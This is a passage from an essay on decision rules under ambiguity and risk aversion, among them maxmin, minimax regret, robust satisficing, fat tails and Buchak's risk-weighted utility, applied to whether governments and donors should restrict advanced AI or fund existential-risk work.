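In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave axioms for a rule that fits this behaviour, called maxmin expected utility. We calculate each option's expected utility under every probability we haven't ruled out, then choose the option whose lowest expected utility is highest. If the unknown urn could be anywhere from 30% to 70% red, a $100 bet on either colour has a lowest expected value of $30, compared with $50 for the known urn.

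For the government, both options have their lowest expected utility at p = 50%, where Proceed has 50 and Restrict has 65, so the rule favours Restrict. At the midpoint of the range, 27.5%, Proceed would be ahead by 72.5 to about 67.

Both policies do worse as p rises, so only the upper end of the range matters, and the rule favors Restrict whenever that is above one third. Under this rule, a government that thinks p could be anywhere from 0% to 34% should restrict, but one that is sure p is 33% should proceed. The rule passes the fading test only if the upper bound falls along with our best estimate. If our best estimate drops to one in a million but we still can't rule out 40%, the rule still favors Restrict. If we can't rule out any probability from 0% to 100%, the rule becomes plain maximin.

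The result therefore depends heavily on who sets the upper bound. One respondent at the February 2026 summit estimated 95%, while the median superforecaster in 2022 estimated 0.38%. If every sincere estimate counts as "not ruled out", the most worried expert's estimate determines the policy.

The economist Charles Manski proposes a more disciplined way to set bounds. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (2026), he recommends reporting the range that follows from the data and credible assumptions, and criticizes the "incredible certitude" of exact predictions that rest on weak foundations. For example, if 30% of the people in a survey don't answer a yes-or-no question, the data alone leave a range 30 percentage points wide for the true share of yes answers. We can narrow it only by assuming something about the people who didn't answer. We have no data on how often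 superintelligent AI causes extinction, so the corresponding range is 0% to 100%, and any narrower range comes entirely from assumptions. Experts who propose an upper bound should therefore say which assumptions exclude higher figures.

Mogensen and Thorstad object that maxmin expected utility gives extreme probabilities too much power. They compare the probabilities we haven't ruled out to a committee in which a single pessimist can overrule all the moderates. Farber prefers a compromise, α-maxmin, which takes a weighted average of each option's worst and best expected utility, with a weight of α on the worst. Here Proceed's expected utility ranges from 50 to 95 and Restrict's from 65 to 69.5, so Restrict wins if α is above about 0.63. Farber likes that the rule makes officials state openly how pessimistic they are. But α-maxmin also ignores every expected utility between the worst and the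 best.

Minimax regret can also use a range of probabilities. In a medical example, Dominitz and Manski show that a doctor who follows this rule should treat a patient aggressively if the midpoint of the possible illness probabilities is above the threshold for treatment. By the same reasoning, the government should proceed, because the midpoint of 27.5% is below the threshold of one third, so two defensible rules for ambiguity lead to opposite decisions on the same evidence.

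### Testing policies across many models

Robust decision making, which RAND researchers developed around 2000, relies less on any single formula. Analysts run computer models under hundreds or thousands of sets of assumptions, look for the conditions in which each policy fails, then revise the policies and test them again. An early study by David Robalino and Robert Lempert compared carbon taxes, technology subsidies and a mix of the two across 1,611 combinations of assumptions. The mix could do better than taxes alone if people's preferences varied and the new technology became either cheaper with scale or easier to judge with use.

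The researchers usually recommend "robust satisficing", choosing a policy that does well enough across the widest range of plausible futures. The choice of policy can depend on the threshold for "well enough". Suppose p is between 5% and 50% and the government wants an expected value of at least 60. Restrict achieves this across the whole range, but Proceed does so only up to p = 40%. If the government wants at least 70, Proceed achieves it up to p = 30% and Restrict never does.

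Mogensen and Thorstad raise a deeper problem. When two policies succeed in different parts of the range, we have to judge which part is larger, and this looks like assigning probabilities after all. If we count every value of p from 5% to 50% equally, we seem committed to an average of 27.5%, and could then maximize expected value. They suggest a possible reply, that the set of probabilities represents our imprecise state of mind and is not a list of candidates for the one true probability, but are unsure how persuasive it is. They also doubt that anyone has justified aiming for "good enough" over seeking the best robust policy, though they reach no firm verdict.

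A recent climate study shows how much the choice of rule can matter. Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, built 100 models from published components and found the best emissions policy under each. They then tested all 100 policies in all 100 models. The policy with the smallest maximum regret ends net carbon dioxide emissions in 2050, nearly thirty years earlier than a policy that maximizes average welfare with equal weight on every model. Under the minimax regret policy, warming peaks at 1.8°C to 2.6°C, depending on the model, compared with as much as 5°C across all the policies.

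A regret-based rule favours caution because emitting about 500 billion tonnes too much carbon causes, on average, four times as much regret as emitting the same amount too little, and the largest regret is about fifteen times as great.

Aversion to regret may not explain the whole thirty-year gap. The policy with the lowest *average* regret also reaches zero in 2050. If regret is a simple difference in welfare and every model counts equally, minimizing average regret over a list of policies is the same as maximizing average welfare over it. The equal-weights policy was not on the list of 100, so some of the gap may come from which policies were available or from how the study measured regret. The study also had few models of what cutting emissions costs, so it could have missed cases where rapid cuts would cause great regret, and its policies never change as people learn more.

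An AI version of this study would need a similar set of models. Narayanan and Kapoor deny that anyone has such a model of technology and its governance. A set that described many ways for AI to go wrong but few ways for restriction to go wrong would also favour restriction from the start.

### Fat tails

A different approach is to keep expected utility and examine how our ignorance affects the probabilities. The economist Martin Weitzman did this in a 2009 paper on climate change, which contains a result known as the dismal theorem.

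Let y be the logarithm of future consumption relative to today's. Suppose y follows a normal distribution, but we have to estimate its spread from a limited number of observations. We may have underestimated the spread, so we average over many possible normal distributions, some of them very wide. The result is a Student t distribution, which has fat tails. Its density falls only as a power of the distance from the centre, whereas a normal density falls much faster, like e^(−y²). With ten observations, the chance of a result at least ten times the estimated spread below the centre is about 2 in a million. If we knew the spread exactly, the chance would be less than 1 in 10^23.

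In a standard model of risk aversion, an extra unit of consumption is worth e^(−θy), where θ measures risk aversion, so its value grows exponentially as y falls. To find the expected value of one more guaranteed unit, we multiply e^(−θy) by the density of y and add up over all values of y. The total is finite under the bell curve but infinite under the t distribution, whose tail shrinks only as a power of y, too slowly to offset the exponential growth. If θ is above 1, the expected loss of utility is infinite too. More data make the tail thinner, but no finite amount of data makes these expectations finite.

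Society should then apparently give up almost anything today for a little more consumption in the worst futures. Dividing the probability of the whole tail by a billion doesn't change this, because a billionth of infinity is still infinite. The theorem therefore fails the fading test as badly as maximin does.

William Nordhaus, who pioneered economic models of climate change, replied that the theorem holds only if the tail is fat enough and utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. The second condition implies that people would pay almost everything they have to avoid a tiny chance of having nothing, which they don't.

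Extinction suggests a natural cap on losses, since it would leave nothing more to lose. If that cap is L, the expected loss from the tail is at most L times the tail's probability, so it approaches zero as that probability falls. Weitzman recognized that any practical calculation needs some such cap. But the result then depends heavily on L, and if L includes 10^52 future lives, the cap is too high to give much protection against fanaticism.

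### How much risk would a planner accept?

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) calculate how large a risk of extinction would be worth taking for the benefits of AI. In their simplest case, a planner acting for humanity decides whether to accept "transformative" AI, which would outperform people at every economically valuable task. Consumption grows by 1.75% a year if the planner rejects it, while accepting it leads either to immediate extinction or to much faster growth. The planner discounts the future at 3% a year, so a year a century from now counts about 5% as much as this one. The calculation does not include astronomical future populations.

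With growth of 30% a year if AI goes well, the highest acceptable risk depends enormously on θ:

| Risk aversion (θ) | Highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | anything short of certainty |
| 1 | about 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | about 0.001% |

The planner should accept AI if (1 − p) × W_A is greater than W_0, where W_A is total welfare if AI goes well and W_0 is welfare without it. When θ is above 1, utility has a ceiling. Growiec and Prettner assume that people today are already close to it, so, as in Tarsney's argument, bounded utility makes the planner more cautious about extinction. At every value of θ in the table, the planner accepts AI once the risk is low enough, so the model passes the fading test. At θ = 2, however, the risk must be about 1 in 87,000 or lower.

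Growiec and Prettner prefer θ = 1.5, which fits most studies of individual behaviour. The acceptable risk they calculate also depends on the level of consumption at which life is no better than death. Their published figures imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times that level. If it were ten times that level, the same formula with θ = 1.5 would give an acceptable risk of about 20% instead of 0.28%. The 0.28% figure is therefore far too sensitive to these assumptions to serve as a safety standard.

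Their case for spending more on safety is more robust. Even at θ = 1, where utility has no upper limit, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. But that figure is for removing the risk completely, and the planner would give up far less for a research programme that cut it by a thousandth.

Growiec and Prettner acknowledge another limitation of their model. θ determines both how much the planner dislikes risk and how willing the planner is to trade consumption now for consumption later, so they cannot change one without changing the other.

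## Giving bad outcomes extra weight: Buchak, Pettigrew and aversion to making no difference

Growiec and Prettner's planner dislikes risk only because each extra unit of consumption adds less utility than the last, which is the only way expected utility theory can represent caution. The philosopher Lara Buchak thinks a rational person can also be cautious about utility itself. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, illustrates the idea with a birdwatcher who enjoys every new species equally. She is certain to see 49 new species at one nature reserve, while at another she has a 50% chance of seeing 100 and a 50% chance of seeing none. The second reserve has the higher expected utility (50 versus 49), but choosing the first hardly looks irrational.

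Buchak's rule is called risk-weighted expected utility (REU). It starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well. For outcomes with utilities u₁ to uₙ, from worst to best:

REU = u₁ + r(P₂)(u₂ − u₁) + r(P₃)(u₃ − u₂) + … + r(Pₙ)(uₙ − uₙ₋₁)

Here Pᵢ is the probability of getting at least uᵢ, and r rises from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(x) = x, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(x) = x², a 50% chance of an improvement counts as 25%, so the second reserve is worth 25 birds. With r(x) = x^k, a larger k means more risk aversion, and the rule approaches maximin as k grows without limit.

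In the example of the government deciding on advanced AI, r(x) = x² gives Proceed a value of 100(1 − p)² and Restrict a value of 60 + 10(1 − p)². Restrict has the higher value when (1 − p)² is below two thirds, which happens when p is above about 18%. Under expected value, p would have to be above about 33%.

Buchak thinks some attitudes to risk are too cautious to be reasonable, which limits how far the threshold can fall. Mogensen (2024) reports in *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future* that Buchak puts the limit close to caring five times as much about the bottom half of outcomes as about the top half. At that limit, r(0.5) is 1/6, or k about 2.6, and the threshold is about 15%.

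The rule passes the fading test in this example. A worst outcome with probability p gets a weight of 1 − (1 − p)^k, which is roughly kp when p is small. At k = 2, a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction counts as two in a billion, so the priority fades almost as it does under expected value. If the stakes have no upper limit, large enough stakes can restore the priority at any probability under either rule, but here they need to be only about 1/k as large.

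Risk aversion also does little to avoid the result of the opening calculation, in which a project that cuts the probability of extinction by one in a trillion beats a charity that saves 1,000 people for certain. Suppose that humanity either goes extinct or goes on to have 10^16 future lives, and that the baseline probability of extinction is 10%. With r(x) = x², the project is worth about 18,000 lives, up from 10,000 under expected value, while the charity is still worth 1,000. If the baseline were 90%, the project would be worth only 2,000 lives, because survival would then be unlikely and a risk-averse person gives less weight to unlikely good outcomes.

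### Insurance and lottery tickets

Buchak has compared three kinds of charitable programme along these lines. In the example, the world faces a small chance of a terrible event worth −100 and a small chance of a wonderful one worth 100, and is otherwise worth 0. "Existential insurance", such as work against nuclear war, cuts the chance of the terrible event by one percentage point. An "existential lottery ticket", such as a plan to settle other planets, raises the chance of the wonderful event by one percentage point. A steady programme, such as handing out bednets, adds about one unit of value if neither event happens. All three raise expected value by 1.

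Risk aversion gives them different values. The table shows how much each programme adds if both events start with a 5% chance and r(x) = x². It also shows the results if the two existential programmes might change the probabilities by anything from zero to two percentage points and the donor follows α-maxmin with three quarters of the weight on the lowest figure.

| | Expected value | Risk aversion | Ambiguity aversion | Both |
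|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential insurance | 1 | 1.91 | 0.5 | 0.96 |
| Steady benefit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Existential lottery ticket | 1 | 0.11 | 0.5 | 0.06 |

A risk-averse donor ranks insurance first, the steady benefit second and the lottery ticket last. When the expected values are equal, this kind of risk aversion favours the insurance, although people often defend bednets as less risky than work on extinction. Ambiguity aversion favours bednets. For a donor with both attitudes, the answer depends on which is stronger, and with these numbers they almost cancel out.

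The ambiguity in this comparison concerns only what the programme achieves. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) point out in *On the desire to make a difference* that extinction risk is itself extremely ambiguous, and they see no particular reason to think that trying to reduce it makes the future of the world more ambiguous. So someone who dislikes not knowing how the world will go has no clear reason to avoid such work.

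### When survival could be worse than extinction

Buchak's insurance protects against the worst possible outcome. Pettigrew reaches an alarming result by adding an outcome worse than extinction. His model measures utility in years of extraordinarily happy human life, and its long futures contain 10 billion people at a time for a billion years.

| Future | Utility | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10^19 | 1 in 100,000 |
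| Long but mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10^11 | about 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10^4 | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable | −10^19 | 1 in 10 million |

A donor can support a Happy Future Fund, which lowers the probability of extinction by 10^-5, or a Quiet End Foundation, which raises it by the same amount through peaceful means. The probabilities of the other three futures adjust in proportion. The Happy Future Fund clearly has the higher expected value, adding about a billion units, because the happy future is 100 times as likely as the miserable one.

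With r(x) = x^1.5, the order reverses. The happy future gets a weight of (10^-5)^1.5, or about 3 in 100 million. The miserable future gets about 1.5 times its probability, or 15 in 100 million. The miserable future counts almost five times as much as the happy one, so the donor should support the Quiet End Foundation. This takes only moderate risk aversion. A birdwatcher with the same attitude would value an even chance of seeing 100 species or none at about 35 species for certain.

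We can calculate where the order switches. Let a be the probability of the happy future and b the probability of the miserable one. A slight rise in extinction risk shrinks both by the same small fraction, d. The weight on the happy future, a^k, then falls by kd × a^k, while the weight on the miserable future, about kb, falls by kd × b. Hastening extinction is therefore better when a^k is less than b. With Pettigrew's probabilities, this happens when k is above 1.4, or about 1.41 once the mediocre futures are included.

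Pettigrew finds that the result at k = 1.5 holds whatever the baseline probability of extinction. It fails if art, knowledge and other goods roughly triple the value of the happy future without making the miserable one worse. It can also fail if the charities spend some of their money on improving whatever future occurs.

The result is even more sensitive to how unlikely a long happy future is. If that future had a 10% chance and the miserable one were still 100 times less likely, at 0.1%, k would have to exceed 3, which is above Buchak's rough limit of 2.6, before hastening extinction came out ahead. Pettigrew's version also depends on a one-in-ten-million chance of something unimaginably bad, so it could itself be accused of fanaticism. Someone who ignored probabilities below one in a million would ignore the miserable future but still count the happy one, and so would support survival.

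Pettigrew says he doesn't know what overall conclusion to draw, and hopes the paper won't change the direction of anyone's philanthropy. His target is longtermism, the view that our most urgent priorities are to ensure a long future for humanity and to improve it. He argues that longtermists cannot assume that morality requires them to maximize expected value, and that without this assumption their theory of what is good may have repugnant implications.

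Buchak and Pettigrew use the same formula but disagree about which outcome is worst. If it is extinction, preventing extinction makes the outcome that a risk-averse person cares about most less likely. If a long miserable future is worse, preventing extinction slightly raises the probability of the worst outcome as well as the best.

This matters for AI because AI could go wrong without causing extinction. Pettigrew imagines a miserable future in which an oligarchy enslaves most people, and advanced AI could make such a regime easier to maintain. A hostile AI might also keep people alive in terrible conditions.

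These possibilities strengthen the case for restriction if restriction prevents them too. Suppose that p is 20% and r(x) = x². If uncontrollable AI always causes extinction, Restrict beats Proceed by only 66.4 to 64. If a quarter of that 20% is instead lasting misery worth −100, Proceed falls to about 54 while Restrict stays at 66.4. But a safety measure that merely turned extinction into survival under a hostile AI would make things worse, and restriction that helped a dictatorship entrench itself might do so too.

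Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, make a similar point against Pettigrew. Someone who fears a miserable future can work directly against its causes, such as permanent totalitarianism. Whatever one's attitude to risk, it is better to replace a given probability of misery with the same probability of a good or mediocre future than with the same probability of extinction. They also doubt that humanity could die out quietly, since people want children. Realistic ways of hastening extinction include war, runaway climate change and a rush towards dangerous AI, all of which could leave survivors in misery. Advanced AI might disempower humanity without killing everyone. This reply seems decisive against hastening extinction in practice, though it leaves open whether a painless extinction would be better if someone could arrange it.

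Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also describe a strange consequence of Buchak's rule. Suppose that civilizations on Earth and another planet have a 70% chance of both becoming utopias and a 30% chance of both becoming dystopias. A risk-averse humanity plans to end itself because it considers this gamble too dangerous. If it waits before doing so, it has a 50% chance of developing the technology to prevent civilization on the other planet too. Waiting seems harmless, but with r(x) = x² it lowers the value of the plan from −2 to −15.5. This is because waiting adds a middle outcome, in which both planets are empty, that reduces the weight on the best outcome more than the weight on the worst.

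### Whose attitude to risk should count?

Most people can avoid Pettigrew's conclusion if they are free to choose a smaller k. His second argument is meant to apply to everyone. A mountaineer leads seven companions on one rope and must decide, without consulting them, whether to attempt a dangerous stretch. Three of the eight would rather go down. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back, because when a choice could harm other people we should combine their attitudes to risk and give extra weight to the cautious ones. On this view, even a donor who likes risk should choose cautiously for future people, because most people are risk-averse and future people probably will be too. Buchak defends the stricter principle that, when choosing for someone else, we should assume they have the most cautious reasonable attitude to risk unless we know otherwise.

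Kowalczyk and Venkatesh think that a duty not to expose people to serious harm without their consent would explain this intuition more naturally, though they do not claim that such a duty exists. They also argue that the principle becomes unworkable when our choices affect who will exist. For example, a child born now might face a gamble and grow up to be cautious, while a different child born later would have a safe life and grow up to love risk. If we defer to the child we actually have, either choice turns out to be wrong, because the cautious child's attitude favours the later birth and the risk-loving child's attitude favours the earlier one.

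Mogensen raises a different problem, using a lottery with 100 tickets and two people who are both risk-averse. Under the first policy, Afryea gets $1 million for certain, and Beom-seok has a 10% chance of $5 million. Under the second, Afryea has an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing, while Beom-seok has an 11% chance of $1 million. Both people can reasonably prefer the first policy. But the prizes are assigned to tickets so that, whichever ticket comes up, the two policies pay out the same amounts, differing at most in who gets them. A utilitarian who cares only about total welfare must therefore be indifferent between the policies.

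Respect for each person's attitude to risk favours the first policy, so Mogensen concludes that this ideal doesn't fit the utilitarianism Pettigrew combines it with. Pettigrew answers in *Utilitarianism and risk* (2023) that we need to justify only our choice of r to the people affected, not the resulting act. Mogensen replies that the second policy maximizes REU for total welfare under every possible r, so appealing to a shared r cannot show any respect for what these two people want. If one drops utilitarianism, that reply seems to me only partly right, but then Pettigrew's argument no longer addresses the view it was aimed at.

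Adding up each person's REU would respect their attitudes to risk, but Mogensen argues that this isn't possible for the long-run future, because a person who exists in only some possible outcomes has no welfare in the others and so has no defined REU. A donor who worries about future generations may still be risk-averse, but needs a reason other than deference to those generations.

### Wanting to make a difference

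Many donors who call themselves risk-averse are actually worried that their own money might achieve nothing. This is difference-making risk aversion. Greaves and colleagues argue that it conflicts with benevolence, which they define as preferring whatever makes the world better. Their example "Swap and sweeten" uses a fair coin and a small bonus, x.

| | World if heads | World if tails | Difference made if heads | Difference made if tails |
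|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Option A | 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Option B | 10 | 20 + x | 0 | 20 + x |

Under both options, the world has an even chance of being worth 10. Otherwise, it is worth 20 under A and 20 + x under B, where x is a positive bonus. B is therefore better for the world by stochastic dominance, the principle behind Wilkinson's Egyptian argument. But someone averse to making no difference prefers A if x is small enough, because A always achieves something. If they apply r(p) = p² to the difference they make, they prefer A whenever x is below 20.

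Groups of such people can do even worse. Suppose that Rio and Renzo each choose between a safe project, which saves two lives and causes a slight harm, and a risky one, which saves either four lives or none. If both choose the risky project, exactly one will succeed, so together they are certain to save four lives and cause no harm. But if the harm from the safe project is small enough, both prefer it, and together they save four lives and cause two slight harms. Greaves and colleagues call this collective defeat, and show that aversion to ambiguity about one's own effect can also lead to it.

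They do not claim that these preferences are always wrong. Someone may want a meaningful life and feel that years of work on extinction risk would be wasted if it changed nothing. But they doubt that this defence is coherent for people who find meaning in benevolence, since those people would be giving up some of the good they set out to do.

### What the attitudes do to real budgets

In 2023 Laura Duffy modelled the effect of these attitudes in *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?*, written for the research organization Rethink Priorities. Duffy compared malaria nets, road safety laws, campaigns for hens and shrimp, and two kinds of existential-risk project, one risky and one conservative. The risky kind has a larger expected effect than the conservative kind but is less likely to work and more likely to backfire. Duffy modelled both kinds with benefits lasting 100 to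 1,000 years and again with benefits lasting 10,000 to 100,000 years.

The table gives some of the results for the longer period. A score of 3 means at least 1,000 units of benefit per $1,000, each extra point means ten times as much, and a negative score means the project is worse than doing nothing. The units differ between columns, so only scores in the same column are comparable.

| | Expected value | Risk aversion about the world | The same, with high ambiguity aversion | Risk aversion about the difference made |
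|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky existential-risk project | 5 | 4 | −4 | −5 |
| Conservative existential-risk project | 4 | 3 | 3 | −3 |
| Cage-free campaigns for hens | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Malaria nets | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Ordinary risk aversion leaves existential-risk work at the top. Adding strong ambiguity aversion rules out the project that might backfire but not the reliable one. Aversion to making no difference rules out both, and it doesn't have to be strong. In Rethink Priorities' model, none of the existential-risk projects would be funded by someone who would give up saving 10 people for certain only if the alternative had at least a 3% chance of saving 1,000. Someone maximizing expected value would need just a 1% chance. If r is a power function, a 3% threshold means a k of only about 1.3, which is less than Pettigrew needs for his result.

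The exact scores are not very reliable, because many of the inputs are guesses and the model covers one small donation at a time, with no diminishing returns. The contrast between the columns is more credible because it follows from how the rules work. By 2026 Rethink Priorities was using eight attitudes to risk and 14 moral worldviews to run a fund that divides donations between global health, animal welfare and global catastrophic risks.

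An individual donor is very unlikely to make a difference, so the verdict depends almost entirely on the choice of attitude. If the campaigner who raises the chance of restriction by one in a million applies r(x) = x² to the difference made, campaigning is worthwhile only if p is above about 99.9999%. This is because the small chance of doing harm gets double weight, while the small chance of doing good gets almost none. A million people who reasoned this way would all decline to campaign, even if they agreed that p was 90%. Donors may still choose bednets because they want to know that they helped someone, but they should not describe this as caution on behalf of the world.

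A government has a much larger difference probability, but it must also decide what counts as doing nothing. If Proceed is the default, restricting loses 30 points when AI is controllable and gains 60 when it isn't. With r(x) = x², a government averse to making a harmful difference restricts only if p is above 58%. If Restrict is the default, it lifts the restriction only if p is below 18%. At p = 40%, it therefore keeps whichever policy it already has. A government that applies the same r to the state of the world, rather than to the difference it makes, restricts above 18% whichever policy is the default.
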